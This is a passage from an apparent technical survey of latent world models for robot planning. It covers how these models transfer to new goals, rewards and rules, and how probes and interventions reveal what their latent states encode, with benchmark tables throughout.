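Predictions improved greatly with every data source in the table, which strongly supports the claim that missing data causes bad predictions. The benefit for planning is less certain. Adding recordings of random actions gave a slightly lower planning score than adding none, and each score comes from only three attempts per task. Hansen and Wang point out that planning towards a goal visits a narrow set of states, which random actions may rarely reach. The curious agent is also best kept to a laboratory or a simulator, because it deliberately takes actions whose results the model predicts least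 reliably.

The variety of training data can matter more than its quantity. When Wang and colleagues trained their adaptive model on 16,000 recordings in total, it succeeded with unfamiliar blocks in 51.9% of attempts if the recordings covered four shapes, and in 45.8% if they covered one. The improvement is modest, and the unfamiliar blocks had the same colours and physics as the training blocks.

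Training on large collections of ordinary images and video can help the encoder. On Hansen and Wang's unseen tasks, a general-purpose video encoder and decoder reproduced images far more accurately than Hansen and Wang's own, until they trained theirs on those tasks. But a good encoder doesn't give the predictor or the planner any experience of acting. Changing the agent's colour barely affected DINO-WM, which has a pretrained encoder. However, its predictor had learned only from an expert's recordings of Push-T, and the system failed on 80% of the tasks generated from random movement.

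## What transfers to new goals, tasks and environments

DINO-WM mostly failed on Push-T tasks that differed from its training recordings only in their starts and goals. A model that had learned how pushes move the block should succeed despite this change.

A new goal is the mildest of the three kinds of change described earlier, the others being a new task and an environment with new rules. With a good model, the agent can reuse these parts:

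| What changes | Puck example | Encoder | Predictor | Goal or cost | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop at position 3 instead of 1 | Keep | Keep | Encode the new goal | Keep only if it takes the goal as an input |
| Reward or task | Reach position 1 with the least pushing | Keep if it records what the reward depends on | Keep | Write a new cost | Retrain |
| Rules | A second puck on the line | Keep if it can represent the new scene | Correct or retrain | Keep | Retrain |

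### New goals: planning compared with trained policies

The best evidence for latent planning comes from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared PLDM, one of the JEPAs from the previous section, with five methods that learn a policy. All six learned from recordings without rewards, across 23 datasets that varied in quality, size and coverage.

In the simpler of the two environments, the agent is a dot that has to pass through a door to reach a random position in another room. Each method learned from about 3 million recorded steps. In one condition, the dot passed through the door in about a third of the recordings, and in the other it never did.

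| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM came last when the recordings were good. Sobal and colleagues suspect that a method that learns only the dynamics gains little from recordings of skilled movement. When the recordings had no door crossings, the first four methods did much worse, probably because their training never paired a start in one room with a goal in the other. PLDM's success rate also fell by more than half, and its lead over HIQL is small compared with the variation between training runs.

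HILP was unaffected, although it has no predictor. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space. So a good measure of distance helped more than a predictor on this test. This fits the earlier evidence that planning with an accurate model works badly when latent distance is misleading.

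PLDM did best when recordings were scarce and succeeded in almost half of its attempts with only a few thousand recorded steps. PLDM and HILP also did best with recordings of random movement and with recordings only 16 steps long, even though the longest journeys take about 90 steps. A predictor can learn from short recordings because each step is a complete example of the dynamics.

PLDM's clearest advantage was in new mazes. The agents trained on recordings of random movement in 5 to 40 mazes, each with walls placed at random on a four-by-four grid, and were then tested in layouts they had never seen. In a single fixed maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. In unseen mazes, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even after training on just five layouts, and the other methods got worse as the test mazes became less like the training ones. A predictor has to learn that walls stop the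 agent, which is also true in new mazes, while a policy trained on a few mazes can rely on memorised routes.

This flexibility makes PLDM slower than GCIQL, which took 0.12 seconds of computation per episode in the two-room task, compared with 13.4 seconds for PLDM. Both environments involve only navigation, so the agent never has to move an object.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

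Recordings of random movement cover the effects of every action almost everywhere, but most robot recordings are made while pursuing a goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models trained on goal-directed recordings can handle new goals. The team includes two of LeWorldModel's developers.

They took four standard tasks and created eight variants:

- **TwoRoom**, where the agent crosses between two rooms. In TR-Route it follows a triangular route instead.
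- **Push-T.** In Avoid-T the agent moves to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T it lays the block across the target, turned the opposite way, to form a plus sign. In Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the target.
- **Insert-Peg**, where an arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg the arm moves around the box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out.
- **Cube.** In Cube-Hop the gripper moves between points and leaves the cube alone. In Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

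None of the variants changes the physics. Nam and colleagues also checked each relevant quantity separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle and the action, and required nearly all of its values to be common in the training recordings, so only the combinations are rare. For example, an agent may often have been far from the block and often have moved left, but rarely have moved left while the block was on its right.

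All the models learned only from recordings of the original tasks. The table gives the share of planning attempts that succeeded. The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) has the same encoder and predictor design as LeWorldModel (LeWM) but prevents collapse with an action-inference loss instead of SIGReg. DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The last column gives results for a predictor of LeWM's type trained on the oracle state.

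| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | Oracle state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 100% |
| TR-Route (free movement) | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| **Push-T** | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% | 93% |
| Avoid-T (free movement) | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% | 71% |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% | 81% |
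| **Insert-Peg** | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% | 74% |
| Avoid-Peg (free movement) | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% | 17% |
| **Cube** | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% | 30% |
| Cube-Hop (free movement) | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% | 95% |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% | 19% |

The most striking drop was on Avoid-T, where LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%, even though moving across an empty part of the table is easier than pushing a block into place. The contact results are harder to interpret because pulling a peg out may be more difficult than putting it in. No model in the comparison was trained on recordings of the variants, so nobody knows how high the scores could have been.

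The planner could also correct its course only once, because it executed all 25 steps of a plan before observing the environment again and had 50 steps in total. More frequent replanning might have prevented some failures.

### How a predictor learns to ignore the action

Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to the behaviour policy, along the lines of the earlier puck recordings in which every push followed the rule $a = 1 - p - v$. Let $f(s, a)$ be the true next state and suppose the behaviour policy always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. Then the predictor

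$$\mathrm{pred}(s, a) = f(s, \pi(s))$$

fits every recording perfectly, whatever action it receives as input. If the policy varies its actions a little, the recordings on average follow

$$p(s' \mid s) = \int p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

A predictor that learns only the left-hand side learns what usually happens next, not what each action would cause. This barely increases training error when $\pi$ nearly determines the action. In Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can usually predict that the agent will get closer without using the action. That prediction is wrong in Avoid-T, where the planner has to compare ways of moving elsewhere.

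To look for this shortcut, the researchers fed LeWorldModel's predictor a recorded state $s$ and replaced the recorded action $a$ with each of nine others. They measured how much the predictor's internal representation $\phi$ changed:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{a'} \lVert \phi(s, a) - \phi(s, a') \rVert$$

In all four base tasks, this sensitivity was lower where the expert's goal left the least freedom. In TwoRoom, this is where the expert heads for the passage, and in Insert-Peg, it is where the arm carries the peg to its slot.

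This is suggestive, but an accurate predictor can also have a low sensitivity score. Several actions leave an agent beside a wall in almost the same place, so even a perfect predictor would score low there. A stronger test would compare each score with the real effect of the nine actions in the simulator.

The shortcut cannot fully explain the failures on Avoid-T either. The oracle-state predictor learned from the same biased recordings and succeeded every time. LeWorldModel's short-range prediction error on Avoid-T was only 1.4 times its error on Push-T, and DriftWorld and IRASim had lower errors on Avoid-T than on Push-T, although neither completed a single attempt. So the recordings held enough information about free movement. Much of the failure must come from how the encoders handle unfamiliar scenes, or from a latent distance that gives little weight to the agent's own position.

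### When new combinations need no extrapolation

With the oracle state, planning performance held steady or improved in every free-movement variant and got worse in every contact variant. Prediction error also rose more on the contact variants. Over five steps, this predictor's error was 54 times its base-task error on Extract-Peg, 476 times on Stack-T and 940 times on Cube-Diagonal. It was at most 1.5 times the base-task error on three of the four free-movement variants and 14 times on the fourth, Cube-Hop.

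These ratios look worse than they are because the errors on the base tasks were tiny. On Push-T the error was 0.000005, so 476 times that is still only about 0.002, and the planner solved 71% of Stack-T. Another oracle-state predictor, based on DriftWorld, had a smaller error on Cube-Diagonal than on Cube, but its error on Cube was about 0.05, as large as the first predictor's error after the change. A ratio near one can therefore mean that a model transfers well or that it was poor to begin with.

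Nam and colleagues offer a condition that explains the difference between free movement and contact. If each variable's next value depends on only a few of the present variables and actions, a scene can be new as a whole even when every small group of inputs that determines a next value is familiar.

For example, an agent and a block can occupy different cells on a line of ten in 90 ways. The agent can step left or right, which gives 180 combinations of arrangement and step. If the recordings come from an expert that always steps towards the block, they contain 90 of these combinations and none in which the agent steps away. But while the agent isn't touching the block, its next position depends only on its present position and its step. There are 20 such pairs, and the recordings contain 18 of them, because the block is sometimes on the agent's left and sometimes on its right. The other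 two are steps off the ends of the line. A predictor that has learned to ignore the block during free movement can therefore predict steps away from it without extrapolating.

The formal version allows different mechanisms in different regimes, such as free movement, contact and grasping. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the largest error that the learned mechanism for variable $k$ makes on inputs covered by training. If the new task needs only covered inputs in each regime, then

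$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(s, a) - f(s, a) \rVert \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$$

Four variables with errors of at most 0.01 each give a total error of at most 0.02, however unusual the scene.

Where a T-shaped block goes when pushed depends on the combination of its angle, the point of contact and the direction of the push. Recordings of an expert who always pushes the block into the target lack many of these combinations, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate to predict how the block moves when pushed out again, even if it is given the exact state. The condition also assumes that training has found the separate mechanisms, and nobody has proved that it will when the recordings come from experts.

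### New rewards

A planner can sometimes perform a new task after a trivial change to its planning objective. Sobal and colleagues tested whether PLDM could flee a second agent that chased it along the shortest path. They encoded the chaser's position as if it were a goal and reversed the sign of the objective, so that the planner moved away from it. Without retraining, PLDM escaped more often than HILP, whose direction of travel they also reversed. The other four methods couldn't be tested on this task because their policies only accept positions to reach.

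Most tasks can't be defined by distance from a single goal state. For example, a planner that must keep a cup to the left of a knife has to extract both positions from the latent state before it can calculate the reward. The reward predictors in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 avoid this step by predicting reward directly from the latent state, but they predict only the rewards they were trained on.

Training on many tasks at once, as in the 30-task version of TD-MPC2, lets one model perform more tasks. Success on those tasks isn't transfer, though, because the model has already learned their rewards.

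Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, separate the reward from the rest of the model. They add a small network to DreamerV3 that estimates a few named variables $m$, such as the agent's coordinates, from the latent state $z$. The reward may depend only on those variables:

$$p(r \mid z) = \sum_m p(r \mid m)\,p(m \mid z)$$

Suppose the reward is 1 in one cell of a grid, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in that cell's column and 0.8 that it is in that cell's row. If the two estimates are independent, the probability of a reward is 0.72. To set a new task, a person replaces only the rule $p(r \mid m)$. The latent state can still hold information that the named variables omit, such as which way the agent is facing.

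The model was trained with a single goal in each of five environments: four sets of rooms and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent was then tested with the goal moved to the opposite room, or the boxes' targets moved to the opposite side. It planned with Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising ones more. Across the new tasks, it succeeded in 75.6% of attempts when training included the true values of the named variables in every state, and in 69.6% when training included them only in a few places, such as the centres of the rooms. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%. Most of the failures would therefore have happened with a perfect model too, because the search was too small for distant goals.

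The agent can also train a new policy inside the model, without further experience of the environment. With full labels, this worked quickly in all five environments. DreamerV3 adapted in only one, even after the researchers recalculated the rewards in its old recordings. But DreamerV3 had never mastered the original task in two of the five, so its failure to adapt in those two can't be attributed to poor transfer.

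The experiments tested only new rewards that moved a target, which by the definitions used here are goal shifts written as rewards. The method should also handle a reward for avoiding part of a room, since that depends on the same coordinates. It cannot handle a reward for picking up the red box unless someone listed colour as a variable before training. Labels matter even for listed variables, because a network trained only on the original reward can adopt any encoding that solves the original task, and a new rule would then reward the wrong states.

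### New rules

When rules change, people can usually learn the new ones by trying things. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called WorldTest. An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment with no reward and unlimited restarts. It then gets a question that it can answer only if it has learned how the environment works.

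Their version has 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each world comes with three tasks:

1. The agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct final picture from six options.
2. One rule changes without warning, and the agent has to say when.
3. The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given state, without restarting.

Humans scored 90.2%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the first five language models, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on hidden pictures, 19.8% on rule changes and 55.8% on planning. Guessing would score about 17% on hidden pictures, and an agent pressing buttons at random reached about 40% of the planning goals within 1,000 steps.

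The human score overstates a typical person's lead over the models. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent an engaged person. On tasks marked right or wrong, a problem therefore counts as fully solved if five of the twenty people solve it. Each model had one attempt. The gap between people and models is still too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

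When exploring, people also made more use of restarting and waiting, which each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions they tried. For each of the first five models, the two together made up less than 7%. After a restart, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as one would to test a guess. Lack of experience explains only part of the models' low scores, since Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the environments' rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people. The models often kept their first account of the rules even after seeing evidence against it.

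Newer models are better at this. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own notation for the rules of games it had never played. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with agents based on Claude Opus 5 in games with unfamiliar rules. The best students did better when a game required a new strategy, and the agents did better when it required long sequences of actions or exact calculation. After a bad round, students set a personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat a reliable but mediocre approach. In one game, the successful agents built explicit models by writing programs to work out the hidden rules and check their predictions.

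These results are only indirect evidence about latent world models, because neither study tested one. WorldTest includes an agent with a perfect simulator of each environment, and that agent scored lower than people on all three kinds of task. Its methods were crude, since it looked for rule changes by taking random actions and searched only ten steps ahead when planning. Even so, its scores make it unlikely that a better predictor would be enough. An agent in a new environment also has to choose informative experiments, and a latent world model trained on fixed recordings has no part that does this.

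### The latent state, the data and built-in structure

Two models in the goal-shift experiments come close to isolating the effect of the latent state. The Sensorimotor World Model and LeWorldModel learned from the same recordings with the same type of encoder and predictor. They differed mainly in the loss that prevents collapse, though the Sensorimotor World Model also receives one past image where LeWorldModel receives three. The Sensorimotor World Model kept its success rate in all four free-movement variants, including 85% on Avoid-T against LeWorldModel's 27%. A latent state that records the effects of actions can therefore determine whether a model transfers to a new goal without new data.

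It didn't help enough on tasks that involve contact, where the same model fell from 85% to 32% on Stack-T and from 70% to 24% on Extract-Peg. Predictors given the exact state also got worse on these tasks, so a better encoder alone is unlikely to prevent the drop. The recordings need to include more ways of touching and moving objects, or the model needs some built-in assumption that covers the missing ones.

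PLDM's success in new mazes may owe much to such an assumption. In that experiment, its latent state was a map of 26 by 26 cells containing 12,168 numbers, almost as many as the image itself, and the researchers supplied the velocity directly. The predictor was a small convolutional network, which applies the same rule everywhere on the map and predicts each cell mainly from a patch of seven by seven cells. It was therefore almost certain to learn that walls stop the agent wherever they stand. The architecture builds in the condition about small groups of inputs. The comparison with trained policies does not separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of this design.

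The latent state strongly affects transfer in tasks that involve free movement, provided that the recordings show each action in enough places. In tasks that involve contact, coverage and structure matter more. The model transfers to a new reward if the planner can extract the relevant variables from the latent state. So far, the most reliable way to ensure this has been for a person to name and label those variables during training.

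## What people can read from a latent state

If the variables in a latent state aren't labeled during training, people have to work out afterwards what its numbers mean. This can still be hard when there are only a few numbers. LeWorldModel compresses each image to 192 numbers, but a rotated latent space would satisfy its training loss equally well, so no particular number has to represent an object's position.

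Suppose the encoder stores a puck's position perfectly, but along a random direction in the 192-dimensional latent space. The correlation between any one of the 192 numbers and the position is then typically about $1/\sqrt{192}$, or 0.07. Someone who plots the numbers one at a time will find nothing that looks like a position, although the right weighted sum of them recovers it exactly.

### Probes, controls and interventions

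A linear probe is a search for that weighted sum:

$$\hat y = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $\hat y$ is the probe's estimate of a quantity such as position. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the true value, then test the probe on new examples. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can recover quantities that the latent state encodes nonlinearly. But its success reveals less about the model, because the probe does more of the computation itself.

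A high probe score doesn't prove that the model learned anything, so researchers also need a control, such as the same network before training. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained a network on recordings from a real robot arm, including force sensor readings. A probe recovered the current force with an $R^2$ of 0.88 from the trained network and 0.91 from the untrained one. The untrained network scored this high because the force was one of its inputs and its random weights did not erase it. Training did help with predicting the force 0.4 seconds later, raising the $R^2$ from 0.38 to 0.47.

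Nor does a high score prove that the model uses the quantity. Suppose the puck's latent state is $(p, v, v)$ and the predictor uses only the second number. A probe that reads the third number recovers the velocity perfectly, but editing that number has no effect on the forecast. To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene on the latent state, for example by replacing one component with its value from another situation:

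$$z' = z + (u \cdot z_{\text{donor}} - u \cdot z)\,u$$

where $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $z_{\text{donor}}$ is the latent state from the other situation. If the model uses the quantity, its forecast should change as if the quantity itself had changed. An edit of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

Interventions can also miss a quantity that the model uses. If the latent state holds forty copies of the velocity and the predictor averages them, raising one copy by 1 raises the average by only 0.025.

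### LeWorldModel's 192 numbers

LeWorldModel's results on Push-T are encouraging for anyone who hopes to read a small latent state. Maes and colleagues trained probes to recover from it the agent's location and the block's location and angle. The table shows how closely the probes' estimates correlated with the true values.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear probe | LeWorldModel, small network | PLDM, linear probe | DINO-WM, linear probe |
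|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Block's location | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.745 | 0.979 |

A correlation of 0.902 leaves about 19% of the variation in the angle unexplained. The small network recovers most of the rest, so the latent state contains the angle, but not entirely as a weighted sum.

Maes and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the 192 numbers back into a picture. The decoder recovered the scene, even though LeWorldModel's training involves no reconstruction. On Cube, decoded rollouts showed the overall layout but lost some details, such as the angle of the gripper. A decoded rollout is probably the easiest way to see what a model predicts, but it can mislead, as when Hansen and Wang's decoder drew the walls of a maze from the training data.

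Another of their tests measures prediction error and needs no probe. When they moved objects to random places mid-episode, the error jumped in all three environments they tried. When they abruptly changed an object's colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Yet LeWorldModel's success on Push-T fell sharply when the agent had a new colour, so the planner can depend on colour even when the latent state seems insensitive to it in one test.

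None of these tests edits the latent state, so they show what it contains but not which parts the planner depends on. One reason to expect a difference is that extra training losses nearly doubled LeWorldModel's success on Push-T but hardly changed its probe scores.

### Motion in video encoders

Large video encoders have far more room than LeWorldModel to spread information out. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2. They trained probes on every layer, mostly linear probes on features averaged over the whole clip. Some clips came from the IntPhys benchmark of possible and impossible events. Another 392 showed a ball rolling in a straight line, in eight directions, at seven speeds and from seven starting points.

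In V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes for impossible events was close to chance in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Probes could read speed and the size of an acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from about a third of the way through. Accuracy on impossible events jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions.

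The jump appears in probes for detecting shuffled frames, but not in probes for counting objects or classifying images. Joseph and colleagues also found that local attention seems to contribute to the jump. At one-third depth, some of the network's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a clip, concentrate on nearby patches and moments. Blocking this attention cut the $R^2$ for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 62%, but hardly changed image classification.

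Direction was much easier to read than to edit. To find out how widely the network spreads it, the researchers fitted a probe, removed everything that probe could read, fitted another, and repeated this until new probes failed. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 independent features at one-third depth, and up to 80 near the output.

They then edited the features so that the probes would all predict a direction of 90 degrees, and checked the result with a separate probe. The separate probe's average distance from this target was 83 degrees before the edit. It stayed above 50 degrees after editing along one to five of the original probes, and fell to 12 degrees after editing along 20 together. Each probe has two outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle, so the 20-probe edit covered 40 dimensions.

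Joseph and colleagues compare their results with what one would expect if the network worked like a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move.

| Expected of a physics engine | Found in the encoders |
|---|---|
| It derives acceleration from velocity | Probes can read acceleration as early as velocity |
| It stores horizontal and vertical velocity | The network separates speed from direction |
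| It uses the same motion variables for different tasks | Features for direction and for impossible events overlap no more than random ones would |
| It stores each variable in a few numbers | Direction takes dozens of dimensions |
| It keeps a separate record for each object | After one-third depth, probes can read direction from patches all over the frame |

They conclude that the encoders represent physics in a way that is spread out and specific to each task, rather than in compact, reusable variables. These representations are still good enough for physical predictions.

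The evidence that direction is spread out is strong, though the exact number of dimensions is uncertain because the editing test had only 240 clips from which to find directions among 1,024 numbers. The evidence against reusable variables is weaker. Even a physics engine would store the result that an event is impossible separately from the velocities it used to calculate that result, so features for the two could have little overlap even if the network had calculated one from the other. Spreading does not rule out a variable either, because a velocity stored in forty copies could still be reused.

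*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, interprets similar evidence more favourably. It tested a 326-million-parameter version of V-JEPA 2 on 400 synthetic clips, again with eight directions. Probes identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of 24 and 100% by layer 7. The information was spread over 57% of the latent dimensions. Removing it at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random latent directions, one of several matched controls.

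The finding carried over to other settings, though not equally well. Removing the direction information had 54 times the effect of the random control in a larger version of V-JEPA 2, but only 5.3 times on real video from the Kinetics collection. When the relevant part of the latent space was moved to a new setting, its alignment score was only 0.35, yet 99% of the causal effect remained. So the location of the information can shift a good deal without changing what the information does.

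Layer 4 is only a sixth of the way through the network, earlier than Joseph and colleagues' one-third. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because picking one of eight directions is easier than estimating an angle. Joseph and colleagues also found traces of direction in early layers, scattered among patches in a form that a probe can partly combine. The workshop paper uses "variable" to mean information with a causal role in the network, while Joseph and colleagues use it to mean a compact quantity that the network reuses.

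What people can read from a latent state also depends on the probe. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) compares V-JEPA models, VideoMAE models and a video generator, LTX-Video. The V-JEPA models scored highest, especially with a probe that can follow changes over time. The paper's stricter test requires every physically possible clip in a scene to be rated more plausible than every impossible one. V-JEPA 2.1 passed this test in 67% of scenes, compared with a chance level of about 17%, and LTX-Video scored at least 19 points lower. Shuffling the frames lowered scores substantially, so the probes were not relying on appearance alone. The models differ in size, age, training data and objective, so the comparison is only weak evidence that predicting representations makes physics easier to read.

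These findings may not apply to models that plan. Joseph and colleagues gave the encoder whole clips, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model, uses the same encoder on one frame at a time, so no single encoding contains the direction of motion. V-JEPA 2-AC also uses the encoder's final output, where probes for impossible events did worse than in the middle layers. When Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on features from different layers, those trained on the middle layers detected impossible events best. Their edits changed the direction that another probe read out, but nobody yet knows whether the edits would change a predictor's forecast or a robot's plan.

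### What training makes readable

Tan and colleagues used models that take actions as inputs, in a simulation called PokeWorld. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness differ from one episode to the next but never affect its appearance. Away from the walls, and leaving out some damping at contact, the object's velocity $v$ follows

$$m\,\dot v = k\,d^{3/2} - \gamma\, m\, v$$

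where $m$ is the mass, $k$ the stiffness, $\gamma$ the drag and $d$ how far the finger presses into the object. When the finger lets go, $d$ is zero and only drag matters. The speed then halves in 1.4 seconds at the lowest drag and in 0.17 seconds at the highest. Mass determines how much a push changes the velocity. Stiffness mainly affects the height and length of the peak in the contact force, and it hardly changes the motion.

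The researchers varied what each model received and what it had to predict, but kept the architecture and the recordings the same. The table shows the $R^2$ of linear probes on stretches of 16 time steps that include contact. The last row is for a recurrent network trained directly to estimate each property from the sensor data.

| Model receives | Model predicts | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
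| Images | Latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger's motion, touch | Latent states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Latent states, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger's motion, touch | Latent states, finger's motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Images, finger's motion, touch | The property itself | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness became readable when the model had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch data. Tan and colleagues argue that storing a property reduces a model's squared error only if that property changes the average outcome the model has to predict. Stiffness barely changes where the object goes, so storing it does little to help a model that predicts only latent states. The force peak, however, depends strongly on stiffness. When they gradually reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss from 4 to 0, the $R^2$ for stiffness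 fell steadily from 0.49 to zero. More flexible probes gave much the same pattern, so the models trained without touch prediction had not stored stiffness in a nonlinear form.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also make position and velocity easier to read from its latent state. Using images alone and LeWorldModel's usual weight of 0.1 for the Gaussian penalty, a model that predicted only the next step had an $R^2$ of 0.05 for the object's position and 0.11 for its velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. A small difference in velocity changes the sixteenth frame much more than the next one. Next-step prediction does not always give such a low score for position. LeWorldModel also trains on it with the same weight, and its positions on Push-T are easy to read.

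The Gaussian penalty also made physical properties harder to read from the latent state. In single training runs of the model that received and predicted everything, cutting the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.005 raised the $R^2$ for stiffness from 0.30 to 0.57, and the scores for mass, drag and velocity also rose. This is consistent with the theorems about Gaussian worlds, which don't apply to PokeWorld because its hidden properties stay fixed throughout an episode and don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

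The recordings of the real robot arm gave a similar result, except that images alone were not enough. A network that received force readings but predicted only latent states had an $R^2$ of −0.16 for the current force, so training had made the force unreadable even though it was in the input. A network that predicted force from images alone scored −0.21. Only the network that both received and predicted force reached 0.88. In the simulation, the model could learn something about stiffness from images, but the robot's small greyscale images probably contain few clues to the force.

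Compactness explains very little of this. All the PokeWorld models in the table use latent states of the same size. When Tan and colleagues added a loss that trained the model to output the hidden properties, the $R^2$ for stiffness reached 0.92, so a state of that size can hold this information. DINO-WM's encoding is 392 times the size of LeWorldModel's, yet linear probes recover the block's angle more accurately from DINO-WM's.

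The input limits what a model can learn. Drag is harder to estimate while the finger is touching the object, when even the network trained directly on drag scored only 0.41, compared with 0.99 when the object was gliding freely. But a directly trained network's scores are not strict upper limits. In the image experiments, it could not recover stiffness at all, while the model that predicted touch reached 0.43. The directly trained network received only the object's path, whereas the model's images also showed the finger, whose rebound may have revealed the stiffness.

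When the sensors do provide the information, the training objective has the largest effect on whether people can read it from the latent state. A designer who wants a robot's operators to read an object's weight should therefore train the model to predict something that depends on weight, rather than just make the latent state smaller.

### Readable quantities that the model does not use

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their models used the information that the probes could read. They trained three more models that received the object's position and velocity directly. One had extra training targets that made the hidden properties easier to read, and another received the true properties as inputs. They then compared each model's prediction of a push's effect with the simulator's result. In the rows for dependence, 1 means the predicted effect varies with the property exactly as it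 should, and 0 means it does not vary at all. A model that predicted no effect from the push would have an error of 1.

| Measurement | Standard model | Extra targets | True properties given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, probe $R^2$ | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, dependence of the predicted effect | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass, error in the predicted effect | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stiffness, probe $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
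| Stiffness, dependence of the predicted effect | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Stiffness, error in the predicted effect | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The extra targets made mass nearly five times as readable but did not improve the predictions for a push. Always guessing the average effect would have given an error of 0.51 for mass. All three models did worse, including the one that received the true mass. The models did better on stiffness because they had to predict the force peak, which was also the quantity tested.

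The cause seems to be the loss, not missing information. Tan and colleagues froze the model trained with extra targets and trained new output networks on the same simulated pushes. An output network trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34, and supplying the true mass only lowered this to 0.33. When the output network was trained to predict the difference between pushing and not pushing, the error fell to 0.19 without the true mass. A planner needs that difference to compare two actions.

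The results for drag showed that the opposite can also happen. The model that received and predicted all the sensor data correctly forecast shorter glides at higher drag, and the change was almost exactly the right size, even though linear probes recovered drag much less accurately than the directly trained network did. In the model with extra targets, probes read drag almost perfectly during glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Someone who read the drag correctly from that latent state and assumed that the forecast followed from it would have been wrong about the forecast.

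In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) found the same gap for conserved quantities, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state, and a linear probe recovered the energy from the network's hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the energy component with its value from another state, using the donor formula given earlier. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the network's prediction was −0.01, and editing a random direction had at least as much effect.

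The energy of a puck on a frictionless line depends only on its mass and speed, so a predictor that has the velocity can forecast the motion without using the energy. A person who found the energy with a probe might still mistakenly conclude that such a network reasons from conservation of energy.

Liao and Cao then trained a new output layer on the same frozen features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends directly on the energy. With this layer, the same edit made the output closely follow the energy, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. Because the original network never changed, the experiment shows only that an output layer trained on a task that requires energy will use the energy component, which is not very surprising.

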